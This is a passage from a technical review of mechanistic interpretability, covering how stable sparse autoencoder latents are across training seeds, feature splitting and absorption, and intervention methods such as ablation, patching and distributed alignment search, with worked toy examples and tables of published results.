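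These matches are far better than chance. Among tens of thousands of random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given latent would usually have a similarity of about 0.15. But two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still far from identical. In the example of the eggs and cubes, the "red cube" direction lies halfway between "red" and "cube", so its similarity to each is 0.71. An SAE with a "red cube" latent would therefore count as sharing the "red" latent of another SAE.

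Latents that appear in only one SAE can still look meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting the latent's activity. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. On average, though, descriptions of latents found in both SAEs scored higher.

A larger experiment found more overlap between SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. On average, a latent in one SAE had a counterpart in about 75 per cent of the others. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. However, the dictionaries were smaller than those of Paulo and Belrose, who found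 that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, and the matching rule was more lenient because it compared only the decoders.

The unstable latents also mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstructions, taking out four unstable ones for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents still worsened the predictions much more. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of descriptions of unstable latents and 11 per cent of descriptions of stable ones. Descriptions of stable latents more often referred to phrases, grammar or meaning.

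The number of stable latents depends on the type of SAE. The table gives Gerasimov and colleagues' results for four designs with similar numbers of active latents. A ReLU SAE is the standard form, with a sparsity penalty. A TopK SAE keeps only the k most active latents, a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, and a HierarchicalTopK SAE is trained for several sparsity levels at once.

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
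| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the designs that reconstructed the activations better were less stable. More training reduced the unstable share of TopK latents, but that share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

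In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that the pessimism about whether SAEs trained from different seeds learn the same features is excessive. They report a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model and want researchers to measure consistency routinely. If every new SAE has different latents, researchers have to label them all again and can't easily replicate a finding about any one of them.

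Their figure is not comparable with the 30 or 42 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found, because it is the average similarity between partners, not the share of partners above a threshold. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.80 and passes the 0.7 threshold, or that a third of the pairs are identical and the rest fall just below it. Consistency of 0.80 is therefore compatible with much of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose describe.

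### Changing the size of the dictionary

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, some latents split into several, an effect called feature splitting. In one small SAE, a single latent was active on base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Neither dictionary is obviously wrong, but they imply different numbers of base64 features in the network.

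Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only divide up what smaller ones already contain. They took eight SAEs for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and transferred latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. In the toy layer, suppose the small SAE has a French latent but none for cooking. Adding a cooking latent reduces the squared error on an English recipe of strength 2 from 4 to 0, so the latent represents something the small SAE lacked. Adding a second French latent increases the error, because the two French latents together rebuild a French text of strength 2 as if it had strength 4.

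Some latents from the larger SAEs reduced the error when added to a smaller SAE, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Others overlapped with latents already there, and Leask and colleagues could swap these in only by removing the latents they resembled. Some of the overlapping latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which feature splitting can't explain. They seemed to be combinations, as "red cube" combines "red" and "cube".

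To test whether SAE latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose data are the dictionary directions of another SAE. It broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many latents, especially in large dictionaries, are therefore not atomic. This does not show that "scientist" is a fundamental unit either, because somebody also had to choose the meta-SAE's dictionary size.

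Feature absorption is a less obvious problem. Suppose an SAE has a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the sparsity penalty is lower if only one is. Training can therefore add the "starts with L" direction to the "lion" latent and leave the general latent inactive on that word. The general latent then appears to detect words that start with L but misses "lion" and perhaps other words that have their own latents. An explanation that relied on its label would be wrong for those words. These errors are easy to find because anyone can check a word's first letter, but absorption in a latent for deception would be much harder to notice.

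A latent can also be active where its label does not apply. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reproduced the basic results of Anthropic's work on SAEs using public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, but the latent for "coffee" was also active on "coffins", and latents with similar themes were hard to tell apart. The two words share their first four letters, so the latent may partly follow spelling, though one example does not establish that.

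A score for how closely a latent keeps to one concept would help, but Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, report that researchers don't agree on how to define or measure this. One existing score for image models uses a separate network to measure how similar the images that activate a latent are. The score depends heavily on the choice of network, which is arbitrary.

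### Random networks and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. A language model described a sample of 100 latents from each SAE, then predicted from the descriptions where the latents would be active. The scores for these predictions overlapped between the trained and random versions of the largest model, but the trained versions of the smallest models scored higher than the random ones.

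A random network can produce latents that are easy to describe because it still responds to the same word in much the same way each time. A latent can therefore pick out "lion" even if the network has learned nothing about lions. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared, the latents' scores fell to about chance.

The latents themselves did differ: in the random networks they mostly responded to one word or a few at every depth, while in the trained networks those in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as would be expected if they represented something more abstract. The comparison therefore casts more doubt on the scores than on the latents. Stability is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although the descriptions could still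 score well.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs that were partly random. The SAEs had 73,728 latents and were trained on Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. One version kept the dictionary directions fixed at their random starting values. Another let each direction move, but only while its similarity to its starting value stayed at 0.8 or above. For one SAE design, descriptions of latents in this second version scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for normal training, and the results on several standard SAE tests were about as close. For another design, the second version explained 79 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for normal training.

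These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they first appear. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction that training selects, so the second version had considerable freedom to learn. When the directions were completely fixed, explained variance was only 58 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs themselves.

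Their experiment with artificial data raises a more serious doubt. They built activations with 100 entries from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and configured the SAEs with the true number of features and the number expected to be active at once. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. The SAEs found the most common features and missed nearly all the rest. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three almost none. So an SAE can reconstruct the activations fairly well without finding the true list of features, even when one exists.

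### Planes and curves

Two SAEs can also learn different individual directions that span the same space. If we rotate the toy layer's three directions by a sixth of a turn, the new directions can still rebuild every point on the plane. But each new direction has a similarity of only 0.5 to the nearest old one, so a comparison of individual latents would find no matches. If the activations were spread evenly around the plane, we would have no reason to prefer either set.

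Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability in GPT-2's SAE latents comes from features crowded into a few dimensions. The unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the region they occupied in one SAE closely matched the region in the others. They also built artificial data with 80 features spread across 32 dimensions and 20 more crowded into a single plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the crowded features reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. This shows that crowding can cause instability, though, as they say, it does not prove that crowding causes all of the instability in GPT-2.

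Some concepts may need more than one dimension by their nature. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked at how Llama 3.1 8B represents ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, with the days arranged in a loop. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster to that of "Thursday" changed the model's predictions gradually too. (A manifold is, roughly, a smooth curve or surface. Bhalla and colleagues admit that their use of the word is partly hope, because nobody knows whether real activations meet the strict definition.)

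An SAE can represent such a loop with a few latents that span its plane and are active together for every day, or it can tile the loop with latents that each cover a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs tend to fall between these two, with many redundant latents, some specific and some broad. Different seeds can put the tiles in different places and so give different but equally valid descriptions of the same loop. Someone who inspected one tile might label it "midweek" and never learn that the network has the days in order. Bhalla and colleagues recovered some of these shapes afterwards by grouping latents by which ones tend to be active together and which exclude each other.

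Temperature and the days of the week are among the most observable concepts, and every reader can label them. But if the network represents them along curves, there may be no single latent for either concept, and it would be a mistake to expect one.

### When can concepts be recovered?

Some mathematical results give conditions under which a search without labels must find the right answer. Song and colleagues use one from the study of sparse dictionaries. Any two dictionaries that fit must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their entries, if the reconstruction is perfect, the data contain enough suitable combinations, and no two sparse combinations of features give the same activation. The toy layer meets the last condition if only one property is present at a time. It fails if two can be present and strengths can be negative, because French at 2 plus cooking at 2 gives the same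 activation as code at −2.

The set of examples in the theorem can be very large. It has k × C(d, k)² members, where d is the number of latents, k is the number active at once and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from d. For the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, with 16,384 latents and 64 active, this number has more than 350 digits. Fewer examples may be enough in practice. Song and colleagues tested artificial data with 16 features, three active at a time, for which the formula gives 940,800 examples. With only 50,000 examples, TopK SAEs recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. But in language models the ReLU SAEs were more stable, so success on artificial data does not necessarily carry over. Real SAEs also leave some of the variance unexplained, and the theorem does not cover them.

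Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat the problem more generally. They model activations as the product of hidden concepts and ask when the activations determine what those concepts are. Without further assumptions, the activations don't determine the concepts. Suppose an activation takes one of two values, u and v, equally often. There might be two equally common concepts, one of which always produces u and the other v. Or one concept might be present three quarters of the time and produce u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while the other is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. Both accounts fit the observed frequencies exactly, but they differ on which concept is present when the activation is v. Under the first account it is certain, while under the second both concepts are equally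 likely.

Ruling out such alternatives requires two assumptions, one about how often the concepts occur and in what combinations, and one about how they produce activations. Each assumption still allows some sets of concepts to be exchanged for others. Squires and Ravikumar prove that, under fairly general conditions, the exchanges that remain possible are exactly those that both assumptions allow. If these exchanges only rename the concepts, the activations determine the concepts.

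In a classic example, a network adds together two independent concepts along different directions. If their strengths follow normal distributions, the activations may form a round cloud, in which case any pair of perpendicular axes fits equally well. If the distributions are not normal, the original directions can be recovered. This guarantee requires the concepts to be independent, but in real text they often aren't. French and cooking, for example, probably occur together more often than by chance. The results also assume unlimited data, and a training run may not find the original directions even when the data determine them.

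### The strong feature hypothesis

The strong feature hypothesis is that a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions, each of which stands for one concept people could understand. If this is true, a long enough list of labelled directions would describe the network completely, and people could check it for dangerous tendencies by reading the list. Few researchers defend the hypothesis explicitly, but enlarging SAE dictionaries until they are complete makes little sense unless something like it is true.

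It is hard to say what would belong on the list. "Dog" might be one concept or a collection of breeds, and "greyhound" divides further into racing dogs and pets. A large enough dictionary could give every text its own latent, as with the memorised images earlier, and that list would explain nothing.

Some directions may also serve a purpose unrelated to any property of the text. For example, a network might count how many times it has repeated a step, as a program does in a loop. A direction that held this count would be real, but the texts that activated it might have no visible feature in common. People who label latents from those texts would probably dismiss it as noise.

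A deeper objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who rejected the idea that a system can only use knowledge it represents explicitly. Suppose a chess player moves a knight correctly by consulting an inner statement of the rule. Something must then apply the statement to the board, and if that also requires a statement, the explanation never ends. At some point the player must just be disposed to move knights correctly. A network's knowledge of the rule might likewise be spread over many computations and have no direction of its own. For the same reason, we can infer from a latent for French that the network has recognised French by a certain layer, but not how it did so.

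These arguments show that the strong hypothesis could easily be false, though not that it is, and a complete catalogue seems unsafe to rely on. Researchers have found directions for many simple properties, and the word "feature" is loose enough that a defender can often stretch it to cover an apparent exception. The question is also separate from the one about seeds, because SAEs trained from different seeds could all find every direction in a network and still miss information that is only implicit in it, in Dennett's sense.

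### What instability refutes

The experiments refute the idea that any one SAE's dictionary is the unique and complete list of a network's features, but such a list could still exist. Korznikov and colleagues designed their artificial data to have one, and most of their SAEs missed it.

If a third of an SAE's latents appear in none of eight others, those eight must be missing many latents that another SAE can find. A developer who searches one SAE's latents and finds none for deception has therefore learned very little about whether the model can deceive.

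The presence of a latent is better evidence, particularly if it recurs. Paulo and Belrose suggest viewing an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. A useful description need not be unique. Two surveyors can lay different grids over the same field and agree about every distance, but neither grid is part of the field. The claims about a network worth trusting are those that hold in every good description, such as that the days of the week lie in a particular plane, or that a direction close to a given one appears in nearly every run.

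This suggests that the tested version of the preference could admit a latent only if it also reappears in SAEs trained with other seeds. This check is practical for small models and need not make the dictionary worse. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary, which explained nearly as much of the variance as an ordinary SAE. When a latent fails the check, the group or plane it belongs to may still pass.

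Probes have a limited advantage here. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local optima in SAE training, where no small adjustment improves the result although a better solution may exist elsewhere. A logistic regression probe with a small penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so two researchers who use the same labelled texts will get the same direction for French whatever their seeds. If they use different texts, they may get different directions. Jayabahu's two truth probes, for example, were both perfect on one set of conversations but disagreed on another.

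## Can interventions show which features a network uses?

A network may never use a direction for French that two researchers agree on, or a latent that reappears in every SAE. Testing whether it uses them requires an intervention. Researchers can intervene on either a probe direction or an SAE latent, so interventions seem to be a neutral way to compare observable and postulated features.

### Ablation, patching and steering

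Ablation removes a feature. In the toy layer, a French recipe produces the activation (1, 1.73), and its reading on the French direction, (1, 0), is 1. To ablate French, a researcher subtracts 1 × (1, 0), so later layers receive (0, 1.73). She could instead set the reading to its average over many texts, which is often closer to what later layers normally receive.

Activation patching replaces a feature's value with its value on another input. For example, a researcher runs the network on an English recipe, whose activation is (−1, 1.73), but changes the reading on the French direction from −1 to 1, its value on the French recipe. Later layers then receive (1, 1.73). In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report an argument for patching over noise or a constant, which may give a component a value that the network would never produce. Patching avoids this, but the patched value and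 the rest of the activation can still form a new combination.

Steering the English recipe towards French by adding 4 × (1, 0) gives (3, 1.73). Perhaps no text produces that activation. If so, the output may be better evidence of how later layers handle strange activations than of how they handle French.

A feature is necessary for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it produces the behaviour. Ablation tests necessity and patching tests sufficiency, and the results can differ. Suppose a network has two detectors for French and replies in French if either is active. Patching either detector into an English text produces a French reply, so each is sufficient. Ablating only one on a French text changes nothing, so neither is necessary. A researcher who ablated them only one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither. Joshi and colleagues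 warn of the opposite mistake, where researchers patch a component, see the behaviour change and call the component "the mechanism". They recommend testing in both directions, but say this still does not rule out other pathways.

An intervention is specific if it changes the intended behaviour and no others. Overlapping directions make specificity difficult to achieve. Ablating French in the toy layer raises the French recipe's reading on the cooking direction from 1 to 1.5. If the network then wrote about food differently, that would not show that it uses French to decide what to say about food.

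### Removing a property that a probe can decode

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used ablation to check whether a network uses the properties that probes decode from it. They removed one grammatical property at a time from BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides.

1. They trained a linear probe for the property on the activations just before BERT's word-prediction step.
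2. They removed the directions that the probe relied on from every activation.
3. They trained a new probe on what remained and removed its directions too, repeating this until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. They gave the remaining activations to the word-prediction step and measured its accuracy.

The repetition matters because a network can store the same property along many directions. Removing the property "this word starts a phrase" took 18 rounds and eliminated 36 directions.

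Removing directions may do damage regardless of what they represent, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing the commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
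| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Elazar and colleagues removed information about six properties from BERT, one at a time, and measured how well it still predicted words. Probes could decode where phrases start, but BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. Part of speech clearly mattered, since removing it did much more damage than removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six are too few to establish much.

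The result for grammatical dependencies is less convincing. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and the procedure removed 738 of them. Removing random directions did nearly as much damage, so the fall in accuracy to 7.1 per cent is weak evidence about dependencies in particular. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the word-prediction step the correct labels for the removed property and retrained it. Accuracy recovered for the other properties but reached only 73.8 per cent for dependencies, so the procedure had evidently removed more than dependency information.

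The phrase result also depends on the task. In this experiment, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2. Removing random directions lowered it only to 57.5 and 57.3. BERT therefore seems to use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to guess a word. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use them in an earlier layer, where this ablation would have no effect. The first experiment therefore rejects only the claim that the final step relies on linearly decodable phrase boundaries to predict visible words.

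### Causal abstraction

Ablation can show that a feature matters without showing what the network does with it. Causal abstraction tests a more detailed hypothesis. A researcher writes a small program, called a causal model, whose variables have meanings chosen by people, and proposes which part of the network carries each variable. If the proposal is right, changing a variable in the program and changing the matching part of the network should have the same effect on the answer.

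Mueller and colleagues use addition as an example. To add 17 and 25, schoolchildren first add 7 and 5, write 2 and carry 1 to the tens. The researchers' causal model has a variable for the carry, which is 1 if the last digits add up to ten or more and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis is that a language model stores the same variable somewhere in its activations.

To test this, researchers perform an interchange intervention with two sums, a base and a source. Suppose the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry. They set the base's carry to the source's value, 0, in the causal model, which changes the answer from 42 to 32. They then run both sums through the network, copying the part that supposedly stores the carry from the source run to the base run. If the network also answers 32, the hypothesis has passed one trial.

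Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of trials in which the two answers match. Here are four trials with invented network answers.

| Base | Source | Carry in source | Causal model's answer after the swap | Network's answer after the swap | Match? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 + 25 = 42 | 30 + 47 | 0 | 32 | 32 | Yes |
| 13 + 24 = 37 | 58 + 26 | 1 | 47 | 47 | Yes |
| 46 + 38 = 84 | 19 + 63 | 1 | 84 | 84 | Yes |
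| 52 + 31 = 83 | 27 + 45 | 1 | 93 | 83 | No |

The accuracy is 3/4, or 75 per cent. But the third trial is weak evidence, because base and source have the same carry, and copying something irrelevant would also have left the answer at 84. With randomly chosen sums, the carries match in about half of all trials, so an intervention that did nothing would score about 50 per cent. Mueller and colleagues therefore add pairs of sums whose carries always differ.

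Trials in which the answer should stay the same still test specificity. One of the benchmark's tasks asks about the country, continent or language of a city. Suppose the base is a question about Paris and the source is about Tokyo. Swapping the country should change the answer to "Which country is Paris in?" but not the answer to "What language do people speak in Paris?" Mueller and colleagues made half of the questions ask about the swapped attribute and half about another, so a method that copies everything about Tokyo gets roughly half of them wrong.

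### Searching for the right subspace

Causal abstraction requires researchers to propose where the network stores each variable, which is often not in individual neurons. Suppose the network that sorts red and blue eggs and cubes stores colour along (0.6, 0.8), with red as 1 and blue as −1, and shape along (−0.8, 0.6), with cube as 1 and egg as −1. A red cube then has the activation (−0.2, 1.4), a blue egg (0.2, −1.4) and a blue cube (−1.4, −0.2).

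We want to give the red cube the blue egg's colour. Copying the first neuron's value from the blue egg gives (0.2, 1.4), which is still close to a red cube. Copying the second neuron's value instead gives (−0.2, −1.4), which is close to a blue egg, so the shape has changed as well. Along the colour direction, (0.6, 0.8), the red cube has the value 1 and the blue egg has −1. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the red cube gives (−1.4, −0.2), which is exactly a blue cube.

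Distributed alignment search (DAS), proposed by Geiger and colleagues, looks for such directions automatically. Before training, the researcher chooses a layer, a position in the text and a number of dimensions for the variable.

1. The method starts with a random rotation of the activation space and assigns some of the rotated coordinates to the variable.
2. For each pair of inputs, it rotates both activations, copies the variable's coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back and lets the network finish.
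3. It compares the network's output with the causal model's answer. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to that answer, so the loss is 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 0.11 if p is 0.9.
4. It adjusts the rotation to reduce the loss and leaves the network's own weights unchanged.

The researcher then measures interchange accuracy on new pairs. Like a probe, DAS starts with a variable that people have named. But a probe's training rewards accurate decoding, whereas DAS rewards swaps that change the network's output in the predicted way. A probe can perfectly decode a variable from a direction that the network stores but never uses, even though swapping that direction alone would not change the output.

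### Supervised subspaces, latents and neurons compared

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues compares several ways of locating causal variables. DAS uses the causal model during training to construct features. Two other methods use it to learn which existing features to swap. One selects among neurons, which in this benchmark means single entries of an activation, and the other selects among the latents of publicly available SAEs. The simplest method swaps the whole activation and doesn't use the causal model during training.

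Besides the carry and the facts about cities, the variables include the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The hypothesis is that a model first works out the position of the answer and then finds the letter there. Suppose the base has the choices A, B, C and D, with the answer in fourth place, and the source has P, Q, R and S, with the answer in second place. Swapping in the source's position should produce B, the second letter in the base, while swapping in the source's letter should produce Q.

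The table gives interchange accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected SAE latents | Whole activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position of the answer | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Letter of the answer | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
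| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS had the highest average on all five variables, and SAE latents did worse than ordinary neurons. Mueller and colleagues are not surprised that DAS did best, since it is the only method that learns its features from the causal model, and they treat it as a standard for the other methods to approach. The poor result for SAEs is more informative, because the neurons were selected in the same way and required no dictionary.

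But people thought of every variable in the benchmark beforehand, so a latent for something nobody has named wouldn't improve an SAE's score, however much the network relied on it. The results are therefore good evidence against using these SAEs to locate known variables, but they provide much less evidence about using them to discover new ones. The benchmark also includes only cases the model answers correctly without an intervention, so it doesn't test explanations of mistakes.

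The carry result shows that failures can be hard to interpret. On another model, Gemma 2 2B, every method scored near chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may have no carry variable, or may store it in a nonlinear form that rotations cannot isolate. Human arithmetic has an obvious carry step, but a network can add correctly in other ways, as the modular-addition networks do using circles.

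A team in a later competition made DAS more flexible by adding nonlinear steps to its training. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team's two variants both raised average accuracy on Llama from 58 to 70 per cent for the country of a city. For the carry, the simpler variant scored 53 per cent, about the same as ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues call for further controls, because a flexible method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with large probes.

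### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

Even a single direction can pass an interchange test for the wrong reason. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for French text and −1 for English text, but later layers do not use it. The second is always 0 on ordinary text, though raising it would make a French reply more likely and lowering it would make one less likely. A different part of the network determines the language of the reply.

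Suppose DAS selects the direction (0.71, 0.71). An English text, (−1, 0), has the value −0.71 along this direction, and a French text, (1, 0), has the value 0.71. Giving the English text the French value adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (1, 1), so the patched activation is (0, 1). The network then replies in French because the second entry is 1, which never happens on ordinary text. The reverse patch gives (0, −1) and makes a French reply less likely. These patches work only because the direction combines an entry that the network ignores with a pathway that is normally inactive, even though the direction seems to carry the language of the text.

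Makelov, Lange and colleagues described this effect in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024) and called it an interpretability illusion. Patching each entry separately reveals it in the example. Neither patch has any effect, because later layers don't use the first entry and the second is 0 for both texts.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in the same year that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered some intuitive and desirable explanations. They argued that the illusions reported in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the subspaces. If they are right, a direction that fails the check might still belong to a good explanation. The toy case is still a problem for anyone who infers normal use from a successful patch alone, and it raises the same problem for Hacking's argument from manipulation when that argument is applied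 to networks.

### When any algorithm will fit

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) considered alignments that can be any invertible function of a layer's activation. They proved that, under the five assumptions listed below, any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it, provided the swapped values come from real inputs.

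- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer, so activations lose no information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for most practical cases but acknowledge exceptions to the second and third. They also prove that, ignoring rounding, the second almost always holds for transformers, the usual design of language models, with random weights.

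The addition example shows roughly why the result holds. A network might add correctly without ever computing a carry. Its activation for 17 + 25 still identifies the two numbers, so a sufficiently complicated function can work out from it that the carry is 1 and store this in a separate coordinate. After the researcher changes that coordinate to 0, the inverse function can select an activation that makes the network answer 32. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The interchange test therefore succeeds even though only the alignment computes the carry.

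The theorem shows only that such an alignment exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. In their first task, a small network receives four lists of numbers and has to decide whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. With rotations, interchange accuracy for variables such as "the first two are equal" fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest the network had used them by then. With a flexible nonlinear alignment, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. It exceeded 80 per cent even on a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50. Accuracy for one algorithm, which copied the first list, stayed near 50 per cent under every alignment, apparently because even the nonlinear alignment was not powerful enough.

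Sutter and colleagues then had language models with 31 million to 410 million weights complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed causal variable recorded the order in which the names appeared. A nonlinear alignment reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, but they could be aligned with the algorithm as well.

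These alignments fitted new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common, so the alignments had not learned a general rule. Researchers can guard against this by testing an alignment on inputs that differ from its training data in some relevant way. Mueller and colleagues already do this for a similar task, with a private test set that contains new names and objects.

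Restricting the alignment to rotations is another safeguard. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained 410-million-weight model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's during training. Intuitively, this suggests that the rotations found something the model had learned, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may learn part of the task themselves.

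Researchers also dispute whether the restriction to rotations matches how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although some linear features need several dimensions. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have clearly nonlinear representations, and Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence for nonlinear encoding in general. Most searches have used linear methods, so the lack of nonlinear examples in large models is only moderate evidence that there are none. Researchers may therefore miss a real variable if they use only rotations, but dropping the restriction may let them find one anywhere.

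### Several explanations that all pass

A successful test could still identify the right explanation if only one explanation could pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this was so in networks that compute Boolean functions, such as "A or B but not both". The networks were small enough to list every candidate explanation, which is impossible for a language model.

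In every case, more than one explanation passed the test. Different parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms were causally aligned with the same network, and one algorithm could be aligned with different subspaces.

Some of this variety may be harmless. In the equality task, Sutter and colleagues tried one algorithm that computes whether the first two lists are equal and another that also computes whether the last two are. Both could be true of the same network, because the first just leaves out a step. The problem is more serious when two explanations predict different results for an untried intervention. A test that both pass gives no reason to prefer the one with familiar labels.

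### From changing an output to explaining it

Joshi and colleagues distinguish kinds of evidence by the claims they support, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If a layer's activations predict refusal, we may conclude that a probe can decode refusal from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, we may conclude that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that we have found the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect would hold for new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

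The third kind of evidence concerns a single case. Suppose a model complied with a harmful request, and someone claims that a certain change would have made it refuse. An average over many prompts doesn't settle this counterfactual, because a patch that raises refusals from 20 to 60 per cent overall might have made no difference to this request. A correct answer for one request also doesn't extend to others without further assumptions about how the model works.

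In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half allowed a stronger reading than the evidence justified. For instance, researchers often write that a component "encodes" a concept after showing only that patching it changes the output. Researchers can make the same mistake with steering. A direction that makes a model more polite gives people some control over politeness, but it may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. Before concluding that the direction carries a variable in the model's own computation, Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that it works on other kinds of text, affects little else and combines predictably with other interventions.

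Failed interventions are often easier to interpret than successful ones. If copying the supposed carry from one sum to another leaves the answer unchanged when it should change, that subspace doesn't represent the carry in the way the causal model specifies. The researcher can reject the proposed subspace whether it came from a human label or from an SAE. She can't yet rule out that the network uses a carry, because it might be represented in another layer, duplicated elsewhere or encoded nonlinearly.

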